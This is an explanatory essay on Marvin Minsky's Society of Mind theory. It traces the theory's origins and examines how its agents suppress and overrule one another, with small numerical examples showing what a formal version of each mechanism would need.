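# Minsky's Society of Mind: how its agents suppress and overrule one another, and the attempts to formalise it

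## Many processes and one body: the problem and its origins, up to 1985

The Society of Mind is a theory that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent, whose connections produce everything people call thinking. Marvin Minsky, a mathematician and computer scientist who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, began developing it in the early 1970s with Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had studied child development under Jean Piaget. Minsky published it in 1986 as a book, also called *The Society of Mind*. The book uses ordinary language, contains no equations, and came without a working program.

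Any theory that divides the mind into many processes has to explain how they share one body. An animal may be hungry, thirsty and frightened at once, but it can move in only one direction at a time, so something has to settle which process controls its legs. Minsky's answer was that the processes compete with, exploit and silence one another. Those words are metaphors, and the people who later took up the problem, from robot builders to auction designers, had to work out what the words could mean in a machine.

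Minsky scattered the theory's mechanisms through the book, and Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) collects many of them. An *agent* is any part of a mental process that is simple enough to understand. It does one small job and has no intelligence of its own; Singh compares its scale to that of a subroutine in a computer program. An *agency* is a group of agents that together do what none of them could do alone. The same part of the mind can be described as either: Grasp is an agent when viewed from outside as something that closes fingers round a block, and an agency when viewed as the parts that move each finger and check the pressure. At any moment some agents are on and the rest are off, and Minsky called the whole pattern the total state of the mind.

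*Inhibition* means that one agent's activity reduces or blocks another's. The idea is much older than computers. William James, quoted in *William James at CERN*, wrote of the mind's "selection of some, and the suppression of the rest" among the possibilities before it. *Arbitration* is a broader term for any rule or mechanism that decides which of several competing agents controls the body or the output, whether or not it uses inhibition.

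### Three ways to settle a conflict

Suppose a round robot, 40 centimetres across, is driving straight at a post 20 centimetres across, whose centre is one metre ahead of the robot's. One process commands the robot to turn 30 degrees left and drive on. Another, which tracks a doorway on the right, commands it to turn 30 degrees right and drive on. Either command would avoid the post, because the robot's centre has to pass at least 30 centimetres from the post's centre, and on either heading it passes 50 centimetres away (one metre times the sine of 30 degrees).

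Under *fixed priority*, a designer ranks the processes beforehand, and the highest-ranked process with a command to give controls the wheels. If left outranks right, the robot goes left and misses the post. The rule is predictable and takes little computation, but it ignores circumstances, so the robot goes left even when the doorway on the right is about to close. The best-known relative of this method is the subsumption architecture, the layered robot control that Rodney Brooks devised in the mid-1980s.

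Under *blending*, the robot multiplies each command by a weight, adds the results and follows the sum. With equal weights the sum is ½ × (−30) + ½ × (+30) = 0 degrees, and the robot drives straight into the post. If the command to turn left gets 70 per cent of the weight, the robot turns only 12 degrees and passes 21 centimetres from the post's centre, which is still a collision. It gets past only when one process has at least about 79 per cent of the weight, which is nearly the same as choosing that process's command outright. Blending works well when the action halfway between two good actions is also good, as when one process steers a robot down a corridor and another keeps it off the wall, but it fails when the action in between is bad.

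Under *winner takes all*, each process has a strength that varies with the situation, and only the strongest controls the wheels. If left has a strength of 0.51 and right has 0.50, the robot makes the full left turn. A moment later, the strength of left may have slipped to 0.49, so the robot swings right, and perhaps left again, while getting nearer to the post. This wasteful switching between goals of nearly equal urgency is called *dithering*, and a winner-takes-all rule needs some extra device to prevent it.

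A designer can build two of these rules from inhibition alone. If the left process inhibits the right one but the right does not inhibit the left, the left has fixed priority. If each inhibits the other in proportion to its own strength, the stronger can suppress the weaker until only one is active, which is winner takes all. Blending needs no inhibition, since every process contributes to the sum.

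In a report to the United States Office of Naval Research, *ONR Final Report 1988*, Minsky (1988) separately objected that once several numbers have been added, nobody can tell from the total what each one contributed. He was criticising connectionist networks, machines that learn by adjusting numerical weights on many connections, but the point also applies to the robot. Its wheels receive the command "0 degrees", which they would also receive if both processes had found the way ahead clear, so nothing in that number shows the rest of the robot that the processes disagreed, or what they disagreed about. Minsky did allow that weighted comparisons probably have a large influence on the last step before an action, where thinking has to stop and the body has to move.

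### What counts as a formalisation

Formalising a scheme of this sort requires four things. The first is a list of states, the values that each agent can have at a given moment. The second is an update rule that determines how the values at one moment lead to the values at the next. The third is an arbitration rule that takes those values and returns the agent, or mixture of agents, that controls the body. The fourth is a property of the whole arrangement that can be proved or tested, for instance that every agent eventually gets a turn, or that control never switches between agents more than once a second.

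The robot at the post has most of this. Its states are the heading and the strength of each process, its arbitration rule is any one of the three, and its property is the clearance of 30 centimetres. The sine calculation proves that fixed priority keeps this clearance and that equal blending does not. The example has no rule for updating the strengths, so nobody can work out whether the winner-takes-all robot settles on a side or keeps switching until it hits the post.

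Minsky would have recognised much of this standard. In a survey of their laboratory's work, *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) held that anyone who takes a theory of vision seriously should be able to build a seeing machine with it. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) wrote that computers had become powerful enough to simulate the minds that Freud and Piaget had imagined, provided somebody describes them clearly enough to program. But he would have balked at the demand for proof. In the same chapter he called the drive to make programs work with perfect logical precision misguided, because flawless programs are possible only in closed worlds whose assumptions never change. The objection has some force, so a property that survives a good test counts as well as a proved one, but a theory still needs at least one property of either kind.

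### Demons, drives and the single explorer

The earliest of these systems with an explicit arbitration rule was Pandemonium, which Oliver Selfridge, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in 1958. He named it after the home of all the demons in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. It recognises patterns such as letters. The psychologist C. George Boeree explains it with the letter R, which has a vertical line, a belly at the upper right and a leg at the lower right. Each of these features has a "feature demon" that becomes active when the feature is present. Above the feature demons are "cognitive demons", one for each letter, which respond to the features of their own letters. At the top, a "decision demon" picks the cognitive demon that shouts loudest.

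The demons' contest can be written as arithmetic. If each feature that is present counts 1, the units for B and D, which respond to the vertical and the belly, each total 2. The unit for K, which responds to the vertical and the leg, also totals 2. The unit for R responds to all three features and has the highest total, 3. In the full model the features carry different weights, and the machine learns by changing them. The states are the loudnesses, the update rule is a weighted sum, the arbitration rule is "take the largest", and the result can be tested by counting how many letters the machine gets right. By the standard above, Pandemonium was a formalisation almost thirty years before Minsky's book.

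Selfridge (1959) argued in *Pandemonium* that a machine should be built this way because a collection of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all affect one another at once. The same argument runs through most later work on societies of agents. Conflict in Pandemonium is milder than conflict between an animal's needs, however. When the unit for R beats the unit for K, the K unit loses nothing and the next letter starts a new contest, whereas a thirsty animal that goes for food instead of water keeps getting thirstier. Selfridge's letter units also do not act on one another, since all the comparing happens at the top level.

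Selfridge and Minsky knew each other well. In *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, which took place in 2006, Selfridge told Husbands that Minsky had worked under him at Lincoln Laboratory for a couple of summers before becoming a professor. He said that people like the idea of Pandemonium "but nobody uses it", and complained that artificial intelligence still relied on a single measure of success when it needed many purposes at different levels. He thought *The Society of Mind* had touched on some of those questions about purpose, in very different terms.

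Students of animal behaviour had meanwhile been studying conflicts in which the losing drive is suppressed. Nikolaas Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist, proposed in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) that an animal's drives form a hierarchy. In the male stickleback, a small fish, the reproductive drive stands above fighting, nest-building, mating and care of the young, and fighting in turn stands above chasing, biting and threatening. Activation flows downward from each centre in the hierarchy, but a block holds it back until the right stimulus appears. The red belly of a rival male, for example, releases fighting. Centres on the same level inhibit one another, which is why the fish does not build and fight at once. Tinbergen also described how a stickleback at the edge of its territory, when its drives to attack and flee are evenly matched, may start digging in the sand as though making a nest, a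 behaviour that belongs to neither drive.

The digging fish is relevant because Minsky's book has a rule under which agents in a long conflict lose control to agents outside it. It is unclear whether Minsky took this rule from ethology. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, Minsky (1998) names Tinbergen, along with Freud, Piaget and the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, among psychologists who had tried to imagine architectures for mental computation. This shows that Minsky knew of Tinbergen's work and thought well of it, but little more. Tinbergen's hierarchy is half complete as a formalisation. It has parts and inhibition between them, but the flow of activation has no units, so nobody could calculate from the diagram when the fish will stop threatening and begin to dig.

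The usual picture in artificial intelligence left no room for conflict. Allen Newell, who with Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had built one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be a "single personality". He imagined it moving over a network of goals "much as an explorer wanders over the countryside", carrying a single context with it. Such a program has many goals but attends to one at a time, so the order in which it visits them decides which takes priority. This suits theorem proving, because a theorem does not change while the program works on something else. Singh takes Newell's passage as a fair summary of what most researchers then believed.

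### The block-copying robot

Toward the end of the 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students built one of the first robots with both an eye and a hand. Its task was to look through cameras at a structure of children's building blocks and build a copy. The work took several years and required hundreds of little programs with names like Move, See and Grasp. Minsky later wrote that this experience, more than anything in psychology, led to the idea of a society of mind.

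The robot's eye gave the most trouble. As Minsky tells it in *Smart Machines*, each researcher began with a favourite method. One would look for the edges of a block and piece them together, but some edges were hidden, some were too faint, and some apparent edges were only surface decoration. Another would look for whole surfaces by their texture and shading, which worked sometimes but never dependably. Vision alone could seldom make out a block's shape, so the robot also had to use knowledge of which objects it was likely to meet. The group eventually concluded that no single method would ever be good enough and that they would have to combine several.

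This went against the accepted practice, which was to find a good method and work on it until the last bug was gone. Minsky recalls that putting rival methods into one system seemed "almost immoral". It also meant that a single program had to arbitrate between methods. If the edge-finder finds one block and the surface-finder finds two, the program still has to decide what the hand should grasp. In Minsky's 1996 account, one part of a brain centre learns when to use a method, another learns to build "suppressors" or "censors" that oppose it, and others learn what to do when methods conflict. That later account is not evidence that the robot worked this way.

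Minsky and Papert's 1971 report calls the kind of control they were after "heterarchical". In an ordinary program, a main routine calls its subordinates in a set order, whereas in a heterarchy control shifts from one program to another according to what they discover. The term leaves open the rule for which program takes over from which. Mixing methods did make the robot more robust, but Minsky admits that neither it nor any of its descendants was ever really reliable. The project showed convincingly that single methods fail at seeing blocks, but this unreliability makes it much weaker evidence that a society of methods would succeed.

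### Messages that agents cannot read

The number of small tasks in seeing and grasping had overwhelmed Newell's explorer, and during the 1970s people at MIT tried several replacements. In 1974 Minsky proposed *frames*, packets of knowledge about a familiar kind of situation. His original memo included an essay by a student, Scott Fahlman, which Minsky later called one of the clearest images of how societies of mind might work. In Fahlman's scheme any number of frames can be active at once, and activating a frame makes all its contents available unless something specifically cancels them. Cancelling is a form of inhibition, and the essay is about the related decision of when to let a fragment of knowledge become active enough to start other processes.

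Carl Hewitt took a different approach in the same MIT laboratory while Minsky and Papert were developing their theory. His actor model, which he was developing in the mid-1970s, was a working society of processes with exact rules. In this model, a program consists of many *actors* that run at the same time and do everything by sending one another messages. An actor that receives a message can reply or pass it on. Hewitt reported in 1976 that this made much of the usual machinery for controlling complex programs unnecessary, because the order of events follows from which messages the actors send to one another.

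They did not adopt it because, according to Singh, they thought most agents too simple to understand the language of other agents, and most messages too complicated to pass around "like currency". The abstract of *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (Minsky, 1977) gives the same concern as the paper's subject, which is how the parts of a mind can communicate when each agent is very simple by itself. An actor that receives the message "the red block is behind the blue one" needs some way to interpret red, behind and blue. If every agent had that ability, none would be simple, and Minsky's theory would explain intelligence by parts that are already fairly intelligent.

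So the agents need a way to work together without understanding each other, which Minsky calls exploitation in the 1988 report. Specialised agencies use different internal languages, and each must learn to use others for their effects without knowing how the others produce them, much as a driver uses a gearbox. Other agencies have to act as managers, because the specialists would otherwise conflict over limited resources, and the managers can handle only summaries of what happens below them.

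Two actors with incompatible plans could in principle negotiate by exchanging reasons and offers, but Minsky's agents are too simple to understand reasons. About all one agent can do to another is turn it on, turn it off or weaken it, which is why inhibition matters so much in the theory.

Minsky and Papert were not always so strict. By 1976 they had a substantial draft of a joint book, which describes the mind as a community of agents with limited powers. Each agent can communicate only with certain others, and none has significant intelligence. Yet the same draft speaks of "sub-persons" and insists that when people talk to themselves, both the conversations and the participants are real. Some of the agents hold knowledge, others hold strategies for dealing with other agents, and some enforce discipline by "censoring" forbidden thoughts. A sub-person who holds a conversation is hard to reconcile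 with an agent that cannot read a message. Minsky and Papert abandoned the draft because they judged the ideas immature, and this difficulty may be one example. Papert turned to education, and Minsky carried on alone.

### K-lines

Parts of the theory then came out in papers. One that Singh quotes describes agents in "quasi-political hierarchies" and says that a coherent personality emerges from communities of doers, critics and censors, without any simple principle behind it. The most definite proposal of the period is in Minsky's *K‐Lines* (1980), a paper about memory that had circulated as a laboratory memo the year before. Most theories of memory suppose that a person builds a representation of what was learned, stores it, and retrieves it later. Minsky suggested that remembering returns part of the mind to an earlier state.

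When somebody has a good idea or solves a problem, a *K-line*, short for "knowledge line", attaches to the agents active at that moment. Activating it later turns the same agents on again. In the section of the 1986 book titled *K-Lines*, Minsky compares it to the guest list of a successful party and gives the example of a bicycle repair. Before starting, the mechanic covers both hands in red paint, so every tool that proves useful ends up with red marks. The next time a bicycle breaks, the mechanic can begin by taking out everything red. The paint records nothing about how bicycles work, only which things helped, including, as Singh notes, some of what the false starts taught.

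K-lines also avoid the problem of messages. Singh describes a type of K-line from the 1986 book that connects to several agencies at once. Recognising an apple activates this K-line, and the agencies for colour, shape and taste each enter the state they have learned to associate with its signal. No agency needs information about the signal's effect on the others.

K-lines are easy to formalise. Let the agents be numbered 1 to *n*, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 when agent *i* is on and 0 when it is off. A K-line is then the set *K* of all agents that were on when the problem was solved. Activating it sets *x*ᵢ to 1 for every agent in *K* and leaves the rest as they were. Minsky called the result a *partial mental state*, since it fixes what some agents are doing and lets the others carry on. This defines the states and part of an update rule, but not how to resolve conflicts between agents. Suppose the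 K-line for bicycle repair includes an agent that makes the mechanic kneel, but the ground is muddy, so an agent for keeping clean is already on and holds the mechanic upright. Both agents now have the value 1, though the mechanic cannot kneel and stand at once.

Minsky saw that K-lines would bring agents into conflict. In *Level-Bands*, a later section of the book, a K-line is linked to some agents more strongly than to others. A K-line for a kite has strong links to properties at one level of detail, and weaker links to finer details and broader ideas. Weakly linked agents tend to give way when other agents conflict with them. For someone who has mostly seen red kites, redness might be weakly linked, so that seeing a green kite easily overrides it. This is arbitration by strength, related to winner takes all, but Minsky gave the links no numerical values and did not say what happens when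 two strongly linked agents conflict.

In another passage that Singh quotes from the papers of these years, Minsky anticipated that some researchers would "cry out for more lower-level details", and replied that the details of a theory miss the point "if machines that use it can't be made to think". Ideas about the overall organisation of a mind were scarce, and Minsky wanted to encourage others to develop them. This is a reasonable defence of thinking about architecture before writing code, and K-lines are a fair example of what the approach can produce. It works less well for conflicts between agents. The robot at the post has the same two processes under all three rules, but the rule determines whether it hits the post.

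## How agents overrule one another in the 1986 book

Minsky discusses conflict between agents mostly in one-page sections that tell a small story about a child or an animal and then propose a mechanism. In the entry on simulation in the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, he writes that nobody had yet run these mechanisms on a computer because older machines were too small and slow and because the theories "are not specified clearly enough". Anyone who builds one of these societies therefore has to supply part of every mechanism, and those additions often determine how the society behaves.

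### Builder and Wrecker

The first story, in section 3.1, *Conflict*, is about a child playing with blocks. One agent, Builder, makes towers, and another, Wrecker, knocks them down. If Wrecker becomes active when there is nothing to smash, it can activate Builder. They conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but Builder is still adding to it. The simplest rule would let Wrecker decide, since it activated Builder. Minsky thinks a real child's mind would be more complicated, so he supposes that a higher-level agent, Play-with-Blocks, activated both of them. Play-with-Blocks competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

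Minsky then assumes that conflicts move upward. A long conflict between Builder and Wrecker weakens Play-with-Blocks, which becomes less able to inhibit the agents for dolls and animals. If the conflict goes on, Play weakens as well, and Eat or Sleep may take control of the child.

Minsky (1986), in *The Society of Mind*, section 3.2, turned this into a general rule, the *principle of noncompromise*. The longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. If the conflict goes on too long, other agents take over. Without some such rule, two evenly matched agents could block each other indefinitely. The rule ends the deadlock without any part of the mind having to work out whether the child's tower is high enough. It also removes agencies that are merely bad at their jobs, since an agent weakens whenever its subordinates are slow,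 whatever the reason. Eat and Sleep eventually win because they grow stronger the longer they wait.

Minsky considers the objection that a good human manager would plan ahead to prevent a quarrel between two employees, or settle it on the spot, before it brought down the whole department. He replies that low-level agents are too simple to do either, though larger agencies might manage it. In a real child, the agency for wrecking might agree to wait for one more block in return for a louder crash. Minsky does not say how large an agency must be to bargain in this way.

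An agency that loses control can keep working internally and be ready for a later opportunity. In section 3.5, Minsky points out that a child can go to bed and still build towers in its head. A losing agent can sometimes even act. When Sleep takes over from Play, Play no longer holds Wrecker back, and Wrecker needs only a moment to kick the tower one last time. Minsky offers this as one explanation for why children smash things when someone calls them away.

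The rule is easy to apply once it has numbers. Suppose Play-with-Blocks starts at a strength of 10 and loses 2 points for every minute of conflict below it, while Play-with-Dolls stays at 6. Play also starts at 10 but loses only 1 point a minute, and Eat starts at 4 and gains half a point a minute. After two minutes Play-with-Blocks has fallen to 6, level with Play-with-Dolls, and the child turns to the dolls. That ends the conflict, so Play stays at 8, and Eat does not catch up with it until the eighth minute. If the child cares little for dolls and Play-with-Dolls is only at 1, Play-with-Blocks would stay ahead of it for four and a half minutes. But Play and Eat are level at 6 after four minutes, so the child goes to eat.

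Minsky does not specify the agents' starting strengths, how fast they lose strength, or the delay between one level and the next. He also does not say whether Play recovers once the conflict below it has ended; if it does not, each conflict leaves the child slightly less playful.

The idea of strength is awkward because Minsky assumes, in the glossary entry on mental states, that every agent is either fully active or fully quiet, so an active agent cannot become weaker without turning off. He defends this assumption on the ground that theories with degrees of activity soon become too complicated to teach anybody much. An agency's strength could instead be measured by the number of its active agents, though Minsky does not propose this.

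In section 3.4, Minsky explains that agents do not always form a hierarchy. See may need Move to push a block out of the line of view, while Move needs See to check the arm's path for obstacles. Each works for the other, so neither is the superior. If they conflict, the principle of noncompromise does not determine which agent should weaken.

Minsky also stated the principle in different ways. In section 3.2, the superior weakens and its whole agency may lose control. In the glossary, it may be better to ignore two conflicting agencies and hand control to a third, independent one. In *Negative Expertise* (1994), Minsky credits Papert with an "Exclusion Principle", under which the conflicting subagents themselves should be inhibited so that others can take over. These rules can produce different behaviour. If Play-with-Blocks had a third subordinate that sorted blocks by colour, the child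 could start sorting under the 1994 rule, but might turn to the dolls under the 1986 rule.

Lutskanov's *Learning with ANIMA* (2021) attempts to make the principle exact by treating the weakening of an agency as a form of learning. In its "semi-formal" model, illustrated with a toy example, conflict among lower-level processes is a sign that their data are unreliable or irrelevant. The conflict therefore changes the weights at the level above, in addition to the changes made by ordinary training. In this model, an agency weakens because conflict within it is evidence against it, a reason Minsky did not give.

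### Papert's principle and the water jars

Chapter 10 applies the principle of noncompromise to an experiment of Piaget's. A child sees two short, wide jars that hold equal amounts of water. The experimenter pours the water from one into a tall, thin jar and asks which jar has more. A typical five-year-old picks the tall jar, while a typical seven-year-old answers that the amounts are the same because it is the same water.

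Minsky explains the difference with three agents. Tall answers "more" because the column of water is taller, Thin answers "less" because it is thinner, and Confined answers "same" because nobody added or removed any water. In the younger child, these agents have a fixed order of priority. Tall decides if it is active, then Thin, and Confined only when both are quiet. Minsky defends this order as sensible for daily life, although it gives the wrong answer for the jars. Children find out who is bigger by standing back to back, and people share out a drink by matching the levels.

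In section 10.4, *Papert's Principle*, Minsky credits Papert with an explanation of how the older child gets it right. The older child has two new managing agents, Appearance and History, rather than a new skill. Appearance manages Tall and Thin. It passes on the answer of whichever is active, but gives no answer when both are. History then decides on the basis of Confined, and the child says "same". Papert's principle is the claim that some of the most important steps in mental growth consist of finding new ways to manage what the mind can already do.

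The principle depends on which agents the managers group together, and only one of the three possible pairs gives the right answer. If Tall and Thin form the group, their disagreement silences the group and Confined correctly answers "same". If Tall and Confined form the group, "more" and "same" silence each other, and Thin is left to answer "less". If Thin and Confined form the group, Tall is left to answer "more". Minsky's rule is to group related agents first. Tall and Thin both compare sizes in space, and he thinks they probably share many agents in the brain, so they would seem alike without anybody having to test every combination.

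Minsky illustrates the stage before the managers develop with a story about his five-year-old twins. Gilbert Voyat, a student of Piaget and Papert, tried the water jar experiment on Julie in the family kitchen. She replied that one jar looked as if it held more, and added, "But you should ask my brother, Henry. He has conservation already." Julie evidently knew a lot about the problem, including that there was a better answer than hers.

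The full *Society-of-More* has further layers. When the experimenter spreads out a row of eggs, the agency Spatial finds that the row is longer but also less dense, so it withdraws. A child who can count then uses the agent Numerical. Otherwise the decision goes to History, which now has two agents. Confined checks whether any eggs have gone, and Reversible recognises that moving them back would restore the row. When agents at one layer disagree, that layer gives no answer and the question passes to the next. This is the closest the book comes to an exact arbitration rule, since a programmer could write it out as a table of cases.

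Minsky is less clear about what happens at the top of the table. In section 10.4 History takes over only when Appearance is silent, so the two never clash. But in section 10.6 he imagines a critic asking whether a conflict between Appearance and History would paralyse the whole society, and agrees that it would, unless there were still more levels and alternatives. The two sections give different results for a flattened pillow that somebody shakes up, which becomes taller but no thinner, without any added feathers. Under section 10.4 the child says "more" and never consults History, whereas under section 10.6 the two managers disagree and the outcome depends on other agencies, including those that deal with frustration, restlessness and boredom.

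Minsky suggests that a brain could add such managers without breaking what already works by building the new version as a detour around the old one. The new version would take control only after it could perform the old one's vital functions. Some process would have to test whether it could, and Minsky does not describe one.

### The animal between food and water

In section 16.3, *Mental Proto-Specialists*, Minsky imagines engineers who build an artificial animal by making a separate agency for each basic need, such as thirst or warmth. If every agency had its own sensors and limbs, the animal would end up with a dozen sets of heads, hands and feet. Most animals avoid this because their agencies share one body. In his glossary, Minsky credits this conception to Tinbergen's *The Study of Instinct*. The credit shows a clearer influence from ethology than his later remarks suggest, but it covers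 only the separate drives, not the principle of noncompromise.

Section 16.4, *Cross-Exclusion*, begins with a scheme that Minsky rejects, a "central marketplace" in which the most urgent need takes control of the body. Suppose an animal is very hungry and very thirsty, but slightly more hungry. It walks to the North Plain, where there is food, and takes a bite. The bite makes its hunger slightly less urgent than its thirst, so it sets off on the long walk to South Lake. After one sip, its hunger is again more urgent, and it turns back. It keeps going back and forth, getting hungrier and thirstier. Switching like this would do no harm at a dinner table, where food and drink are both within reach, but here each switch means another long walk.

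One remedy would be to hold the marketplace less often, but the animal would then react more slowly to an emergency. Minsky prefers *cross-exclusion*, a winner-takes-all arrangement in which each agent in a group inhibits all the others. As the losers weaken, they inhibit the leader less, so even a small initial lead quickly becomes complete control. Minsky writes that the arrangement appears in many parts of the brain, but names none of them here.

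Both schemes start the animal walking toward food, because hunger has the lead in both. Cross-exclusion also makes that choice harder to change. Once one agent has locked out the others, weak outside signals have hardly any effect, and the agent stays active until something strong changes the situation. The group therefore also works as a short-term memory, since it holds a choice even if that choice was forced on it only for a moment. Minsky calls the memory short-term, although it can last indefinitely, because once the choice changes, no trace of the earlier one remains.

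How well this stops the animal's dithering depends on how strong a signal must be to break the lock. Suppose hunger starts at 50, thirst stays at 49, and each bite lowers hunger by 2. In the marketplace, the animal leaves after one bite. If thirst must instead exceed hunger by more than 20 to take over, the animal takes eleven bites, which lower its hunger to 28, and then walks to the lake. If the margin is 60, the animal stays on the plain even after its hunger reaches zero, and cannot leave until its thirst exceeds 60. A small margin therefore leaves the animal dithering, while a large one may let it die of thirst. Minsky specifies neither the margin nor any process that would adjust it. He also does not say what happens when two agents start exactly level, so that the mechanism has no lead to enlarge.

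It is also unclear how cross-exclusion fits with noncompromise. Minsky suggests that cross-exclusion could provide a basis for the principle in parts of the brain where competing agents lie close together. But noncompromise applies to prolonged conflicts and gives control to an outsider, whereas cross-exclusion ends conflicts almost at once and gives control to one of the contenders. If Builder and Wrecker cross-excluded each other, one of them would win within moments and Play would never weaken. The two ideas fit together best if cross-exclusion operates one level up, among Play, Eat and Sleep. A quarrel inside Play would then weaken it until Eat gained a small lead and suppressed it. Minsky does not spell this out, but if cross-exclusion operated at every level, conflicts would end too quickly for noncompromise to apply.

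### Avalanches and how to stop them

Cross-exclusion also protects the mind against runaway activity. Minsky opens section 16.5, *Avalanche Effects*, by conceding that few of the schemes in the book would work if built exactly as described. If each agent activated three others, a single active agent would set off 59,049 others at the tenth step (3^10). If all the agents were active, they would interfere with one another and none could gain control of what it needed. Minsky compares this to an epileptic attack.

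Minsky thinks cross-exclusion is probably the most common safeguard, and he lists several others. *Conservation* makes all activity depend on something in limited supply. He had used this in the Snarc, an early learning machine, by limiting the total electric current available to its agents so that only a few could be active at once. *Negative feedback* uses a device that estimates the total activity in an agency and sends every agent in that agency an inhibitory signal proportional to the total.

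Minsky does not say what proportion of the total activity each agent loses, but that proportion determines whether inhibition damps the whole agency, leaves only the strongest agent active or makes the agency switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose three agents have activities of 10, 6 and 5, which total 21. If the inhibition is a tenth of the total, each agent loses 2.1 and all three continue. If it is three tenths, each loses 6.3 and only the strongest stays active, at 3.7. If it is half, each loses 10.5 and all of them stop. The total is then zero, so the inhibition ends, and the agents all start up again if whatever first aroused them is still there.

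Minsky notes that conservation and feedback are also indiscriminate, because they respond to the amount of activity regardless of whether it is useful. To take usefulness into account, the mind needs the censors and suppressors of chapter 27, which are agents that have learned to recognise particular patterns that led to trouble before. Minsky adds that large systems may be able to work on their own management as they would on any other problem, and that families and cultures supply ready-made rules for thinking, such as law, religion and common sense.

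By 1994 Minsky was putting more emphasis on keeping agents apart. In *Negative Expertise* he doubts that a single large, uniform neural network could do everything a mind needs, because it would build up too many connections and become paralysed by oscillations. He proposes separating the parts enough that some can fail while the rest keep working, but he does not work out how much separation that would take, or how separated parts could still take control from one another.

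### Overruling by roundabout means

In section 4.5 Minsky argues that it would be dangerous if any agency could directly control any other. If Work could turn off Sleep, people would soon wear out their bodies, and if Work could switch on Anger, they would fight all the time. He supposes that evolution removed the direct connections, so agencies have to find indirect ways to influence one another.

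Minsky gives an example from his own experience. He was trying to concentrate on a problem and getting sleepy, so he imagined that a rival, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it first. The wish to frustrate Challenger kept him awake for a while, even though that sort of problem had never interested Challenger. In Minsky's terms, Work exploited Anger to hold off Sleep. The later section *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, in Minsky's *The Emotion Machine*, gives the general method of inhibiting an agent by activating one of its competitors. This relies on something like cross-exclusion, since activating Anger helps only if Anger and Sleep already inhibit each other.

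Agencies also exploit one another for more routine jobs. In section 16.7, *Exploitation*, Thirst needs a cup, but only See holds the knowledge of what a cup looks like. Thirst therefore activates two connections. One puts See in the state it would be in if a cup were present, and the other turns on Find, which can later turn on Get. No picture passes between Thirst and See. Minsky admits that the arrangement is fragile, because if See turns to some other object at the wrong moment, Get will fetch that object instead. He thinks infants often disappoint themselves in this way. He accepts the fault because a process that works some of the time can be improved, unlike one that never works.

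Sharing See raises the problem of arbitration again at a lower level. Suppose Thirst is using See to look for a cup when Builder needs it to look for a block. Cross-exclusion between Thirst and Builder would decide which of them gets See, but then the child could not look for a block while thirsty. Minsky does not explain whether an agency that is exploiting another keeps control of it until it has finished.

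### The B-brain

In section 6.4, *B-Brains*, Minsky adds a mechanism that, unlike the others, does not deal directly with the outside world. He divides the brain into two parts and connects only the first, the A-brain, to the senses and muscles. The B-brain receives its inputs from the A-brain and sends its outputs back to it, so the A-brain serves as its outside world. If the A-brain repeats itself, the B-brain can make it stop and do something else. It can also inhibit activity that looks disordered and move the A-brain's attention to a higher or lower level of detail. Minsky compares the B-brain to a management consultant, who can often see, without understanding a client's trade, that the client is going round in circles.

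A B-brain might well rescue the animal between the North Plain and South Lake. The animal's A-brain keeps cycling between hunger and thirst, and a device that recognised the cycle could break it without any notion of food or water. But the same ignorance leads to false alarms. In Minsky's example, somebody adding up a long column of numbers seems to the B-brain to be stuck in a loop. The B-brain interferes, and the person finds it hard to concentrate and complains of boredom.

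To recognise a loop, the B-brain has to store some of the A-brain's past states and compare them with the present one. If it keeps only the last five, it will miss a cycle of six. If it requires an exact match, it will miss the animal's loop, because the animal is a little hungrier on every trip. Minsky does not say how long the record should be or how close a match has to be. He gives a number only in *Negative Expertise*, in a rule that the B-brain should shift to another agency if the A-brain asks more than three "whys" in a row. He also warns that the whole system might become unstable if the two brains watch each other too closely, and suggests that a C-brain could watch the B-brain. This leaves open what happens when a C-brain and a B-brain disagree.

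### Suppressors and censors

Minsky's theory of agents that prevent mistakes began with an essay about jokes. Freud had proposed in 1905 that censors in the mind block forbidden thoughts, and that jokes give pleasure by slipping past them. This explained jokes about sex and aggression better than it explained nonsense. Minsky (1980) argued in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* that the mind also censors faulty reasoning. In one of Freud's examples, a man orders a cake, exchanges it for a glass of liqueur, drinks the liqueur and leaves without paying. He says he owes nothing for the liqueur because he gave the cake for it, and nothing for the cake because he did not eat it. Each step resembles good reasoning, but the listener learns to distrust the combination.

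Minsky argues that everyday reasoning needs such warnings because no general rule can make it safe. A child may notice that ten is nearly eleven, that eleven is nearly twelve, and so on up to a hundred, and conclude that ten is nearly a hundred. The rule "if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C" is too useful to give up, so the child learns to avoid using it many times in one argument. Minsky says he fears there is no elegant answer to how many times is too many.

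Minsky's 1980 essay distinguishes two ways to block a thought. One is to stop a bad idea after it occurs, and the other is to recognise the states that usually come before it and steer away from them. The essay calls both methods censors. In sections 27.2, *Suppressors*, and 27.3, *Censors*, of the book, Minsky calls the first kind *suppressors* and keeps the name censors for the second. He describes the difference as one between "Stop thinking that!" and "Don't even begin to think that!"

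To learn, a censor needs a short-term memory of what happened just before the mistake and a long-term memory to store the result. In the essay Minsky places censors in the B-brain and says that laughter helps train them. Laughing interrupts the line of thought, which stops the person from acting on it, and keeps the absurdity in attention long enough for a censor to record what led up to it. This would explain why a joke is less funny the second time, since a censor now recognises what leads up to the punch line.

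A suppressor acts after a bad idea has arrived, so the mind loses time going back to find an alternative. A censor acts while other options are still open, so it can redirect the thought without stopping it. But it has to recognise every state that might lead to the mistake, and there are more of these the further back it looks. Minsky says that the memory required would grow exponentially.

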